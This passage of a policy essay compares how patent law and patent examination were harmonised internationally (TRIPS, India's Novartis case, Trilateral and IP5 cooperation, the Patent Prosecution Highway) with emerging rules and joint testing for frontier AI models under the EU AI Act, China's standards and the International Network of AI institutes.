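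Governments have made surprisingly little use of the TRIPS enforcement process. Chien (2016) reports in *Harmony and Disharmony in International Patent Law* that members filed 27 disputes under TRIPS in its first 15 years, 23 of them in the first five. The United States and Europe brought most of the cases but were also among the defendants. As of 2011, the United States was the only country that had lost a TRIPS case and still not changed its law. A large market apparently helps a country resist the rules as well as impose them.

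### Coercion or bargain?

Scholars disagree about why more than a hundred governments signed. Drahos and Braithwaite (2004), in *Who Owns the Knowledge Economy?*, stress power, as does Sell in a more qualified form. Most signatories bought far more technology than they sold, so they stood to pay more in royalties than they would earn. The deal's main opponents had faced American trade action, and the text followed a proposal from the companies that would profit from it. It is hard to see why the United States needed to threaten anyone if the agreement had been an ordinary exchange. According to Chien, the United States went back to unilateral measures after the signing and sought stronger protection in separate trade deals.

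The rival account treats TRIPS as one half of a bargain. WTO members decide by consensus, so any of them could have blocked the result. Developing countries accepted patent rules in return for better access for their textiles and farm goods, and for a dispute system that was supposed to restrain American unilateralism. *When the WTO Works, and How It Fails* (Bradford, 2010) supports part of this by comparing TRIPS with a WTO antitrust agreement that never came about. TRIPS reached deep into domestic law, as an antitrust agreement would have, but the United States and Europe agreed about patents and disagreed about whether they needed an antitrust treaty. Negotiators could also see which countries would lose from patent rules and offer them something elsewhere, but they could not do this for antitrust because nobody knew in advance who the losers would be.

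The two accounts differ mainly over what a country would have faced if it had refused. TRIPS made many poor countries worse off than they would have been with their old market access and no threats, and Bradford accepts that it left some states worse off. But signing was sensible if the alternative was losing that access and facing sanctions, so both accounts can be true. Neither pressure nor the size of the companies explains TRIPS on its own, though. Sell notes that Pfizer also led the campaign for an agreement on foreign investment in the same trade round, and that agreement's supporters found the result disappointing.

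On either account, many governments signed for reasons unrelated to any belief in stronger patents. Such governments would probably adopt the required wording and interpret it as narrowly as they could.

### India and the meaning of the words

India had refused patents on drug products since its Patents Act of 1970, and its generic drug industry had grown up under that rule. After losing a WTO case over its arrangements for storing drug patent applications, India used the full transition period and allowed patents on drug products only in 2005. The law that made this change also added two restrictions. It required an inventive step to involve a technical advance or economic significance, in addition to not being obvious to a skilled person. Section 3(d) also excluded new forms of known substances from patenting unless they were significantly more effective than the known ones.

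Lawmakers aimed section 3(d) at a practice that critics call evergreening, in which a company patents a new salt or crystal of an old drug to extend its monopoly. In the leading case, the Swiss company Novartis applied for a patent on a crystal form of imatinib mesylate, the compound in its leukaemia drug Glivec. An Indian appeal board found in 2009 that the crystal was new and inventive but that section 3(d) still barred the patent. Novartis took the case to the Supreme Court.

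Novartis argued that the crystal form of imatinib mesylate flowed better, was more stable, absorbed less moisture and delivered 30% more of the drug into the bloodstream. In April 2013 the court rejected the appeal. It held that a medicine's "efficacy" means therapeutic efficacy, its power to treat the disease. Better flow and storage were therefore irrelevant. Greater absorption might have been relevant, but Novartis had not shown that it made patients any better. The court also found that imatinib mesylate itself was already known from an earlier patent. Novartis had obtained patents on the crystal form in nearly 40 other countries.

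Critics argue that India's section 3(d) violates Article 27's rule against discrimination by field of technology, since it mainly affects medicines. Defenders answer that TRIPS does not define "invention", and that a rule can address a problem peculiar to one industry without discriminating against it. A WTO panel took a similar view of the non-discrimination rule in a 2000 case involving Canada. Novartis tried to raise the point in an Indian court, which declined to rule on compliance with TRIPS. Switzerland never took the matter to the WTO, so there is no authoritative answer.

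According to UNCTAD's guide, TRIPS sets the criteria but does not harmonise how members apply them, which is close to India's reading. One part of Yu's *TRIPS and Its Contents* (2020) is headed "TRIPS Does Not Harmonize". Chien finds variation even when India is excluded. American and Japanese examiners ask how an invention differs from the prior art but, unlike EPO examiners, do not work out which problem it solves.

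TRIPS did change Indian patent law. Before 2005 a company could not patent an entirely new drug there, and now it can. Section 3(d) may also matter less in daily practice than the Novartis case suggests. Chien cites a study of drug applications which found that India's special restrictions had little direct effect on what its examiners granted. TRIPS settled which subjects a patent office must examine but left open how strict the examination should be.

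### Why deeper agreement failed

Patent officials had also been trying to agree on what the test meant. In 1983 WIPO began discussing an international grace period for inventors who publish before they file. The project grew into a draft treaty on the substance of patent law, which a diplomatic conference in The Hague failed to adopt in 1991. According to WIPO, many of the draft's provisions then entered TRIPS, including the term of protection and the rule on fields of technology. Trade negotiators could include these provisions in a package deal. Novelty and inventive step, which required examiners to think alike, remained unresolved.

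The American rule on competing inventors was a large obstacle. Suppose a mechanic in Ohio had built the engineer's brake, with its heat strip, a year before she did but filed two months after her. In nearly every other country the patent would go to her, because she filed first. In the United States the mechanic could win it by proving the earlier date with notebooks and witnesses, as long as he had not abandoned or hidden the invention. European delegations wanted the Americans to give up this rule in exchange for the grace period that American inventors valued. The 1990 TRIPS draft had also contained a first-to-file clause, but the final agreement did not. In January 1994 the US government announced that it would keep its rule for the time being.

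In 2011, without a treaty, Congress replaced the first-to-invent rule through the America Invents Act, which gave priority to the first inventor to file, starting with applications from March 2013. According to Chien, Congress acted partly to harmonise American law with that of other countries, over the objections of independent inventors and some Nobel laureates. The Act also widened American prior art to include public use and sales abroad. By then American companies had spent decades filing in countries where the filing date determined priority.

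In the meantime WIPO's members had tried again. In 2000 they settled a less divisive matter, the formalities that an office may require of applicants, in the Patent Law Treaty, and later that year they started work on a Substantive Patent Law Treaty. Those talks, which Mossinghoff had described as stalled in 2003, dragged on for three more years. To save them, the American, European and Japanese patent offices proposed in 2004 to begin with a "reduced package". The USPTO's *Patent Law Harmonization* lists its contents as the definition of prior art, the grace period, novelty, and non-obviousness. The offices promised better patents and less duplicated work.

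Many developing countries saw no reason to accept the reduced package. They wanted the treaty to deal with public health and with companies that patent uses of other countries' plants, and the package left most of that out. It would also have narrowed the freedom that India was about to use. WIPO deals only with intellectual property, so this time the talks could not include concessions on textile quotas in return. WIPO's members put the talks on hold in 2006.

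### The case for leaving laws different

Some scholars think the failure was no great loss. John Duffy argued in *Harmony and Diversity in Global Patent Law* (2002) that countries with different laws can suit them to local needs and learn from each other which rules work. In *Harmonization Without Consensus* (2007), Jerome Reichman and Rochelle Dreyfuss argued that a treaty would have fixed standards while courts and legislatures in the leading countries were still debating how patents should treat software and biotechnology. It would also have taken away the freedom that TRIPS had left poorer countries to set their own rules.

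Some evidence supports their view. European law had long let third parties challenge patents soon after grant, and in 2011 Congress created stronger procedures for challenges in the United States. TRIPS also contains a rule that is hard to undo. Chien mentions proposals to give software patents a term of only three to five years, but the 20-year minimum rules these out, even for the United States, which pushed hardest for it.

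Different rules burden people like the brake engineer, who must satisfy each country's version of the test. The argument for different rules is strongest where nobody yet knows the right one. They are useful only if countries look at one another's results and drop their own rule when another works better. The United States took more than a century to switch to first-to-file.

### Legal duties to test AI models

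For AI evaluation, the equivalent of Article 27 would be a rule obliging every country to require certain tests of frontier models made or sold within its borders. Two large jurisdictions already require testing under their own laws.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The heaviest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). They must also reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

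The Act doesn't specify these tests, so the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025. Developers must show that they comply with the Act, and following the code is one way to do so. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before releasing it, and in many cases bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

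The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Act did not let the European Commission enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now request information, test models itself, order a model off the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had full powers for only four months, so it is too early to know how strict it will be.

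China's measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment for services offered to the Chinese public that could influence public opinion. A national standard lists 31 kinds of risk, many of them about political and social content. It specifies a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. This is closer to a patent examination than anything in Europe, because a service can fail. But a model could pass easily and still be very good at building cyberattacks, a risk the European code covers.

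There are some signs that Chinese experts want to go further. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) comes from a Beijing-led group whose contributors include Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei as well as British and French specialists. It recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, and that countries coordinate evaluations so that the evidence is comparable. The report stresses that its contributors do not speak for any government. It also assesses 24 countries and finds most better prepared in institutions than in technical evaluation and verification.

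The United States has more leading developers than either, but testing there is still voluntary, even after a June 2026 government order on the subject.

### Certifying countries and tying the certificate to trade

A European duty reaches foreign companies that want European customers. TRIPS went further by changing the law in other countries. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a way to do the same for AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. An international organisation would set minimum standards for regulating AI and certify the countries whose rules and enforcement met them, rather than certifying companies or models. Participating countries would refuse imports from uncertified countries if the goods contained AI or their supply chains used it. They could also deny those countries the specialised chips that developers need for training.

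The model comes partly from aviation, where each country supervises its own airlines. The UN's aviation agency audits that supervision, and the United States restricts flights by carriers from countries whose supervision falls short. Under TRIPS, by contrast, nobody certifies a country's law, and it counts as compliant until another member wins a case against it.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, bases the incentive on chips alone. Only countries with a certified system for regulating frontier AI could import the most advanced ones. Chip access is an attractive incentive because so few companies control the supply. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three suppliers, while goods under nuclear export controls have 6 to 59 manufacturers.

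Both proposals rest on an argument that one can model on the history of Article 27:

1. The leading AI countries already require much the same tests.
2. Governments with large markets, or control over chips, want other countries to require those tests too.
3. Powerful companies would gain from such a rule and would lobby for it.
4. Those governments can withhold something that other countries need.
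5. They can tell when a country breaks the rule.
6. So they could spread a testing minimum as the trade negotiators spread the three-part test.

The first premise is false for AI evaluation for now. By 1986 the industrial countries had shared a patent test for over a decade and had trained thousands of examiners to use it. Today the EU requires tests that developers largely choose, China requires a different kind, and the United States requires none. The Network's best-practice document might one day do for AI evaluation what the Strasbourg Convention did for patents, but the Network's members have yet to settle some basic questions.

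On the second, Europe has a large market and has been willing to regulate it. Bradford's study suggests that this is not enough, because one precondition of TRIPS was that the United States and Europe wanted the same thing. American trade pressure currently works against regulation. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. Washington could apply the kind of pressure it once applied over patents under Section 301 if a future administration decided that other countries' lax approach to AI threatened American security.

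Companies' support for common AI evaluation standards is mixed. Pfizer wanted stronger patents abroad because they would bring in money, whereas testing costs AI developers money and may delay a release. Developers could still favour a common minimum if it replaced several conflicting standards or bound rivals who test less, and most of the leading American developers signed the European code. A company that releases open-weight models would have more to lose, since it cannot recall a model that fails a later test.

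Trade restrictions provide real but incomplete leverage. A customs officer inspecting a brake cannot tell whether its designer used an AI model from an uncertified country. Models don't need to pass through customs either, since anyone can download GLM-5.2. Belfield's scheme relies on chips because they are physical objects and therefore easier to control. Belfield acknowledges that the scheme weakens if developers can make large gains with better algorithms or spread training over many sites. It would also have little effect on a country that makes its own chips, and it might encourage other countries to start making them.

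Detecting violations may be the hardest part of TRIPS to copy for AI evaluation. Patent laws are public, and when a country refuses to protect a drug, its maker notices the copies on sale and complains to its government. If a country certified careless AI tests, no company would be in the same position to complain, and the results might stay secret. India's example shows that reading the statute would not be enough, so inspectors would have to examine the tests themselves, as aviation auditors examine how a country supervises its airlines.

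The history of antitrust law instead offers a slower path. Bradford notes that when the great powers could not agree on a treaty, authorities cooperated case by case and wrote recommendations and best practices, hoping for voluntary convergence. AI institutes are doing much the same. Companies may also apply European requirements abroad, since it is cheaper to test a model once and release the same version everywhere, although they can also release it late in Europe or not at all.

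If governments did agree on a minimum, they would have to decide how precisely to write it. WTO members have amended TRIPS only once, to help countries that cannot make their own medicines, and the amendment took more than eleven years to enter into force. A treaty that named specific benchmarks would be out of date long before it could be amended, as the saturated science and mathematics tests in CAISI's report suggest. The EU avoided this problem by writing "state of the art" into its law. A treaty could do the same, but each government would then decide what the state of the art requires, much as India's court decided what counts as a more effective drug.

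## Cooperation between patent offices and between AI institutes

While diplomats at WIPO were failing to agree on the substance of patent law, the three largest patent offices were cooperating without a treaty. They started by scanning old documents together, and more than twenty years passed before they routinely read each other's examination files. AI institutes also have no treaty and have begun with technical work.

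### Three offices and too much paper

In the early 1980s, patent examiners still searched mostly on paper, going through old patents by hand to find out, for example, whether anybody had already put a spring-driven wedge in a bicycle brake. As late as 1989, the EPO had 17 kilometres of shelving for such documents in The Hague. Rising numbers of applications were also straining the offices' budgets and staff. Examination in Japan took around four years, and some people expected the wait to reach five or six.

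Mossinghoff, who then ran the US office, explained the idea of cooperation to his Japanese counterpart, Kazuo Wakasugi, at a meeting in Geneva. The US office signed memoranda of understanding, which are less formal than treaties, with the EPO in 1982 and Japan in 1983. The heads of the three offices met in Washington in October 1983 and have met every year since, under the name Trilateral Cooperation. In a statement for the Japan Patent Office's anniversary booklet, *A Brief History of the Trilateral Cooperation* (2012), Mossinghoff said the original aims were to make the offices' computer systems compatible and to share examination work.

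The three offices made much faster progress on computerization. In 1984 they began a project called BACON, short for "backfile conversion", to turn patents issued after 1920 into digital images. It covered 41.6 million documents and gave them a common database. This was a good place to start because the offices all needed the same old patents, could use the same scans, and didn't have to agree on what makes an invention obvious.

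Next, in 1985, the offices agreed on standard codes for characters and images. In 1992 they agreed on a magnetic-tape format that combined text with pictures, which WIPO adopted as a standard three years later. In 1998 they connected their computers through a private network, TriNet. The EPO and the Japanese office then began electronically exchanging priority documents, the certified copies that prove when an applicant first filed, so the brake engineer would no longer have to order one from the first office and deliver it to the second.

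The offices were slower to exchange information that might embarrass them. In *Trust me*, Drahos (2007) found signs in the EPO's annual reports that the offices were at first reluctant to share details of their backlogs. They didn't set up a joint project on coping with the growth in applications until 1989, after what the EPO called "lengthy and difficult negotiations".

### From shared files to disputed cases

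Examiners who search the same documents can still decide differently, so the offices also compared how they reached decisions in technologies where the law was unsettled. In 1999 they published a comparison of how each office treated patents on DNA fragments. A follow-up covered genes whose function researchers had inferred only from their resemblance to known genes, which leaves open whether such an invention has a demonstrated use. In 2001 they published a report on business methods.

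The Japan Patent Office's *Trilateral cooperation* describes two more exercises from that year. In one, the three offices compared their views on hypothetical "reach-through" claims, in which an applicant uses a present discovery to claim future inventions, such as any drug later found to act on a newly discovered protein. They found their views similar. In the other, the offices ran parallel searches on up to 20 international applications on business methods to see whose search tools worked best. A joint test of an AI model closely resembles this second exercise.

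Between 2007 and 2009 the offices extended the comparisons to ordinary questions, including novelty and inventive step. They also compiled a catalogue of where their examiners' practices differ and which statute or court decision explains each difference. The differences remain, but a Japanese examiner reading the European objection to the brake can learn from the catalogue that the EPO reasons from the problem an invention solves, and can then use the car manual without adopting the argument built on it.

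Pairs of offices had been exchanging examiners for some time, and in 2004 examiners from all three first met in a joint exchange. In 2006 the offices opened their examination files to one another, with machine translation into English. That March, the American and Japanese offices also agreed to try the Patent Prosecution Highway, under which one office speeds up its examination of an application that the other has found patentable. This scheme for using each other's results came 23 years after the first meeting.

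The booklet describes all this as steady success, but large applicants were less satisfied. In 2008 an executive of the French company Air Liquide complained that years of talk had failed to reduce duplicated work (Standeford, 2008, *Trilateral IP Offices Under New Pressure To Harmonise Patent Processing*). Alison Brimelow, the EPO's president, conceded that the three offices had not "quite managed to hack it."

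### Five offices, and the present state of the club

By then the three offices no longer received nearly all the important applications. Applications by Chinese residents had risen 834% between 1995 and 2005, and Korean ones had doubled. *Developed Countries Close Some Gaps Between Patent Systems* (Viana, 2007) quotes Brimelow as saying of the three-office group, "This is a club that probably needs to grow." That same year, the Chinese and Korean offices joined the other three in a parallel group known as the IP5.

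The five offices built largely on the work of the three Trilateral offices, which had agreed on a common layout for applications in 2007. The Korean and Chinese offices accepted that layout in 2010 and 2012. The offices expanded their shared files into the Global Dossier, a public website where anyone can follow one invention through all five offices. According to Intellectual Property Watch's *Top 5 IP Offices Advance Patent Harmonisation* (2017), the group also set up a trial in which one searching authority prepares the report on an international application using contributions from the other four.

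Classification took longer. Examiners find old patents partly through codes that sort inventions by subject. If one office files self-adjusting brakes under bicycles and another files them under brakes in general, a search by code can miss half of them. From 2000 to 2011 the three offices worked on aligning their codes in about 80 technical fields and put the results into the international classification that WIPO maintains. The five offices then continued the work in their own project.

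The group handled about 85% of the world's patent applications in 2024, 3.18 million out of 3.73 million, according to *IP5 Agree on New AI-Focused Cooperation* (2026), a release from Japan's industry ministry, METI. Its heads met in Tokyo in June 2026, set up a working group on AI and agreed to reduce the overlap between their existing working groups. The Chinese delegate took part online, according to the European Patent Office's *Artificial intelligence in focus at meeting of world’s five largest patent offices*. The original three offices still meet separately, and the USPTO's *Trilateral Offices meet to discuss ways to enhance patent quality* describes their 43rd annual meeting, held in 2025.

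This cooperation has not fully harmonised substantive patent law. In February 2026, more than 70 officials, applicants and others met in Munich to discuss harmonising it, according to the IP Helpdesk's *Global Stakeholders Discuss Substantive Patent Law Harmonisation at EPO Meeting* (2026). WIPO began work on this in 1983, the year of the first Trilateral meeting.

### Trust in a system

In *The age of Trilaterals and the spirit of cooperation* (2010), Peter Drahos, a law professor who studied patent offices in 45 countries, gives two reasons why offices that served competing economies came to rely on each other. The offices had the same workload problem, and their largest customers, multinational companies, wanted good patents quickly and cheaply wherever they filed. These companies pushed for cooperation directly. An industry group formed in 2003 asked for a common application format, and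 the offices delivered one.

Drahos describes the trust between patent offices as technocratic trust, an expectation that a system will perform reliably, whoever operates it. We usually trust a person because we believe that person will take our interests into account. An examiner in Tokyo cannot know thousands of colleagues in Munich that well, and has reason to suspect that their office favours European industry. The examiner instead relies on a European search report after learning how European examiners search, what their databases contain and how the office checks their work.

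This kind of trust needs personal contact to get started. *Cooperation, trust and risk in the world's major patent offices* (Drahos, 2009) concludes that it grows most strongly through examiner exchanges. In *Interview with Professor Peter Drahos* (2010), published by SUEPO, the EPO's staff union, Drahos adds that the exchanges have to be regular and the training long-term. He also thinks the method would work elsewhere. Rich and poor countries disagree about how to verify each other's greenhouse gas cuts, and he suggests that they set up verification offices and begin exchanging experts.

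Much of the evidence comes from the EPO's work with poorer countries. In 1989 the office trained 66 people from developing countries and sent out 28 experts. By 1996 it was spending almost 14 million marks a year on technical assistance. Visitors saw a search collection of tens of millions of documents, but they worked in offices like Indonesia's, where five examiners shared one computer until about 2005. Argentina, Malaysia, Mexico, the Philippines and Thailand all decided to use the EPO's search results after projects of this kind. Examiners in Vietnam told Drahos that they began reviewing a drug application by looking up what the EPO had done with it.

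These cases show reliance more clearly than trust. When Drahos visited Laos, the patent office had four people waiting for their first computers, and an office like that would use European searches whether or not it trusted them. Drahos says in the interview that high-quality examination is more or less impossible for small, poor countries. The relations among the three large offices are better evidence for his account, because each could have done all its own searching but chose over time to look at the others' work.

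### Who gets to set the rules

Drahos also sharply criticizes the system he describes. Because the large offices cooperate through memoranda, no legislature has to approve their agreements. Smaller offices connect to the group through training, software and databases, and receive standards they had no part in writing. C4SIF's *The Global Governance of Knowledge* (2011), a review of his book, quotes him predicting examination "by a very few and mechanical acceptance by the many." Drahos warns even the large offices against giving up control over examination to such a system.

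Teaching examiners in South-East Asia to process patent applications faster, with the help of European searches, mostly produced patents for foreign companies. The EPO reported in 1995 that 95% of applications in a group of countries in the region came from abroad, 40% of them from Europe. In *Trilateral Cooperation*, Gorman similarly criticises the trilateral group's exclusiveness, and thinks that developing countries and campaigners lacked the organisation to challenge it.

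Much of what the group made was open to others. WIPO adopted its formats as standards, and the public could use its software and citation databases. A small country may also be better off with a European search than with none. But the group grew by admitting the offices with the most applications. Although Indian and Brazilian officials were joining its discussions on work-sharing in 2007, neither country belongs to the five-office group today.

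### The Network's first two years

The American AI institute, then called the US AI Safety Institute, founded the Network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The Network is now about as old as the Trilateral Cooperation was in 1985. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

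The Network's members started testing models together immediately, whereas the patent offices had first spent years on data. In a pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks. A second exercise, in February 2025, covered harmful answers in ten languages, as well as hacking ability. A third, in July 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information. Since then the Network has mostly produced the written guidance described in the section on the Patent Cooperation Treaty, and no further exercise had appeared by October 2026.

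The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025. In June the US commerce secretary gave the American institute, by then called CAISI, the task of writing security guidelines and helping industry develop voluntary standards. In December the Network dropped "Safety" from its name and took its present one. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* reported that the UK had become the Network's coordinator and would steer its work on measurement.

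Britain, which coordinates the Network, and the United States, which founded it, describe its purpose differently. The British AI minister spoke of "uniting nations on evaluation and research" and sharing AI's benefits with everyone. NIST stated in February 2026 that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network and was participating to promote practices that reflect American values. NIST also noted with approval that the members' emerging consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts.

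National interest also played a part in cooperation between the patent offices, as the EPO's work in South-East Asia shows, but it did little harm because the three offices had many of the same customers. A company like Philips files in Munich, Washington and Tokyo, and gains when any two of the offices agree. CAISI's stated aim of countering authoritarian influence is harder to reconcile with expanding the Network. The patent offices brought China in once its applications had multiplied, but the Network would have to admit a country that its founder names as a rival, or at least plainly has in mind.

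### Who designs the tests and who runs them

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports on all three exercises to record what each institute did. It separates authority over design (deciding what counts as harm, writing the tasks and setting the scoring) from authority over infrastructure (controlling the computers and the access to models). The first column of figures below counts the exercises that an institute led, at least in part. The second also includes those to which it contributed new parts, such as tasks or measures, and the third counts those where it ran models itself.

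| Institute | Led | Led or designed new parts | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| European Union | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kenya | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it. In the second exercise, Singapore tested two open-weight models in all ten languages on its own platform and led the analysis. Participants had discussed the categories of harm together, but Singapore wrote the guide for the people marking the answers and built the software that computed the scores.

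Kenya's role grew between the exercises. In the second, its staff marked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the section on that language. For the third, they built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools for them. France was the only other institute outside the leads to do so. Singapore then ran Kenya's tasks on its platform and had them scored under its own framework. Of the four institutes outside the leads that contributed substantially to the design of the third exercise, Kenya is the only one with no record of running a model.

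Money is a doubtful explanation for this divide. Kenya is the poorest member, but the reports do not record Canada running a model in any exercise either, although its staff translated and marked the Cantonese and Farsi tests, wrote up both languages and helped to analyse the hacking results. Adan and colleagues conclude that the divide cannot be reduced to national income and reflects how the exercises allocate the work of running models.

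They rely only on documents and interpret them cautiously. A report may describe the leads' work more fully than everyone else's, and the pilot's report names only its three leads. Canada may have preferred to contribute language skills. Still, the arrangement had a visible drawback in the third exercise, where the automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan staff were well placed to notice the errors in Kiswahili but did not control the scoring tool, and India, where Telugu and Hindi are spoken, is not a member.

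Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant lead at least one part of an exercise, with its own scoring and direct access to the models. In a similar arrangement, the three patent offices in the business methods trial all searched the same applications with their own tools, so the exercise compared their methods as well as the applications. In the second joint test, only Japan and Australia are recorded as repeating part of the work independently.

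### Shared software and shared files

BACON gave the patent offices a common collection of documents that each could search in its own way. The AI institutes instead share programs for running tests, mainly Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, the platform used for the multilingual tests.

Any institute can download Inspect without the UK institute's permission, and CAISI uses it. Two institutes that run the same Inspect test with the same settings avoid many of the accidental differences that make scores hard to compare. A patent examiner's search, by contrast, depends on skill that no one could have turned into a program in 1984.

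But two institutes can both use Inspect and still test entirely different abilities. The Network lacks a counterpart to the patent classification, an agreed list of abilities and harms defined precisely enough that "fraud" covers the same behaviour in Nairobi and Seoul. The patent offices needed eleven years to align about 80 fields, and technologies such as brakes change more slowly than AI agents do. The ten-language test set, with more than 6,000 translated prompts, is the closest thing to BACON so far, though its prompts, unlike old patents, will need replacing.

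The institutes also share staff time, though they have not made public any regular exchange of staff. Adan and colleagues credit about 46 people at eight institutes with writing the report on the second exercise. They compared answers and argued over scoring, which is much of what visiting patent examiners do. But visiting examiners also work in the other office, where they see shortcuts that never appear in written reports.

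### Will trust follow from tools?

People who want the Network to succeed can point to the patent offices and say that it should start with tools, and trust will follow. That rests on several assumptions:

1. The institutes have a common workload that they can lighten by pooling it.
2. The same people work together for long enough to learn each other's methods.
3. Each institute keeps roughly the same job in the meantime.
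4. The group is small, and it includes the authorities whose work matters most.
5. So institutes that share tools now will come to rely on each other's findings.

**Workload.** Patent offices must by law deal with every application, while AI institutes mostly choose which models to test, and none has a four-year queue. Institutes duplicate work when several of them test the same model, but one that is short of time can test less. Their more pressing shortage is of expertise. Few governments could assemble a team of evaluators fluent in ten languages who also understand hacking, and the second exercise gave all the participants access to such a team. That is a good reason to cooperate, but a weaker one than a backlog, which grows every year that officials do nothing. The EU's AI Office may acquire a substantial workload now that it can enforce the AI Act.

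Cooperation between the patent offices survived changes of leadership because the offices had permanent technical staff and working groups that met several times a year. All three heads who met in 1983 had left long before the cooperation produced its best results. The Network is too young for anyone to know whether its evaluators will stay. The British institute had an interim director when it took over as coordinator, and the planned move of three senior American officials to the White House would remove people who know the other members. AI developers also want to hire people with evaluators' skills, while patent examiners' expertise is less in demand outside the patent world.

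The comparison between patent offices and AI institutes is weakest on mandates. Patent offices had the same job in 2006 as in 1983, under governments of every kind. Within two years of the Network's founding, its British and American members had changed their names and shifted their emphasis towards security, and the American one has since changed its name again. This has affected the joint tests. The United States helped to lead the pilot, gave only advice on the hacking tests in the second exercise and did not take part in the third. It stayed in the Network, though, hosting the San Diego meeting in December 2025 and supplying the draft that became the starting point for the Network's first best-practice document. So the Americans are still helping to write the common method but have stopped practising it alongside the others, and according to Drahos, practising together is what builds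 trust.

The US, Japanese and European patent offices could set formats for the world because most patents were in force in their territories, 83% of them at the end of 2004. The Network of AI institutes has ten members, but Singapore and the UK have led every exercise, so its working core is even smaller than the patent offices' was. That core has less influence than the patent offices had, because most leading AI developers are American and the best open-weight models are Chinese. An agreement between Singapore and the UK is useful to other institutes but doesn't commit the governments with power over those companies.

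Even among patent offices, shared tools alone did not create trust. The tools gave examiners the same documents, but examiners could still disagree about them. The comparative studies, the catalogue and the exchanges followed over two decades, while workload and impatient customers kept pushing the offices to work together. The AI institutes lack that pressure, so they would have to deliberately arrange what the patent offices developed slowly.

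The AI institutes could do some of this. Members could each run the same test on the same open-weight model using their own set-up, then publish a list of where their practices differ and why, as the patent offices did. They could also lend each other evaluators for months at a time. The patent offices held their first three-way exchange of examiners in 2004, but they had bilateral exchanges earlier, and none of this needed a treaty. Lending evaluators would be the easiest way for the American institute to rejoin the testing, and staff from Kenya and Canada could return home having run the models themselves.

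## Using another office's examination results

Once examiners could open each other's files, patent offices had to work out how to use them to save time. The engineer's matching applications in Europe, the United States and Japan led to three searches for much the same documents. If a European examiner has already found the car manual, the American and Japanese examiners could spend the time they would have used to search for it on other inventions awaiting examination. In April 2026 the American office still had 776,995 unexamined applications, its lowest figure in two years (USPTO, 2026).

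Reusing another office's results saves work only if the second examiner doesn't repeat the whole search out of caution, and only if the first examiner finishes in time. Some offices tried to solve the timing problem. In April 2008 the Japan Patent Office began giving priority to applications that inventors had filed there first, so that other offices would have Japanese results to work from. The American office tried something similar in 2010.

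The scheme that became widely used is the Patent Prosecution Highway, which Japan and the United States began as a trial in 2006. It lets the applicant choose the timing. "Prosecution" here means the exchange between applicant and examiner that leads to a grant or a refusal.

### The brake on the fast track

Suppose the American office allows the claim that combines the wedge with the heat strip while the engineer's Japanese application is still waiting for an examiner. She can ask the Japanese office to examine it early, under rules that the USPTO's *Patent Prosecution Highway* (2025) sets out.

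First she deletes her broad original claim 1, for the wedge alone, from the Japanese application too. Every claim there must correspond sufficiently to one that the American office has allowed. She then files the request, which costs nothing, before the Japanese examiner has started. With it she sends the American examiner's last letter before the decision to grant, copies of the documents that examiner cited, and any translations the Japanese office needs.

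The Japanese office checks the papers and moves the engineer's application up the queue. Its examiner reads the American findings, searches again where that seems worthwhile, and decides under Japanese law. Suppose the search finds a Japanese motor scooter catalogue showing a clutch with a metal strip that locks it when hot. The examiner may object that a brake designer would have borrowed the strip. She then has to argue against the objection or narrow her claim further, despite the American decision.

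Offices turn down few requests. In 2024 the American office granted 8,227 of the 8,595 requests it received, or 96%, according to the USPTO's *CY 2024 PPH Statistics Data*. Applicants waited about 26 days for a decision and another two and a half months for the examiner's first letter.

### Later versions

In 2006 an applicant could use only the results of the office where she had filed first, even if another office was quicker. In January 2010 the American, European and Japanese offices also began accepting requests based on a favourable opinion under the Patent Cooperation Treaty. The engineer's written opinion was favourable to her claim 2, so she could use it before any national office had examined the brake. In 2011 several offices started a version called MOTTAINAI, after a Japanese expression of regret at waste, which applicants could use regardless of where they had filed first.

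Pairs of offices had negotiated many of these arrangements separately. In 2014 one group of offices set up a common version, which had 28 members by July 2025, and the five largest offices set up another. The African regional office ARIPO joined the first group in January 2026. The whole network has grown to more than 50 offices, according to the Japan Patent Office's *PPH Portal*. Applicants complained that some offices handled fast-track cases much more slowly than others. In response, the Japanese and American offices set a target in 2022 of three months for each letter, which South Korea, China and several smaller offices have since adopted.

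The American office has a separate arrangement with Cambodia and five countries in Latin America and the Caribbean, including Mexico. The owner of a US patent can ask any of their patent offices to grant a matching patent based on the American one, subject to local law. This comes much closer than the Highway to accepting another office's result.

### How much faster, and how much less work

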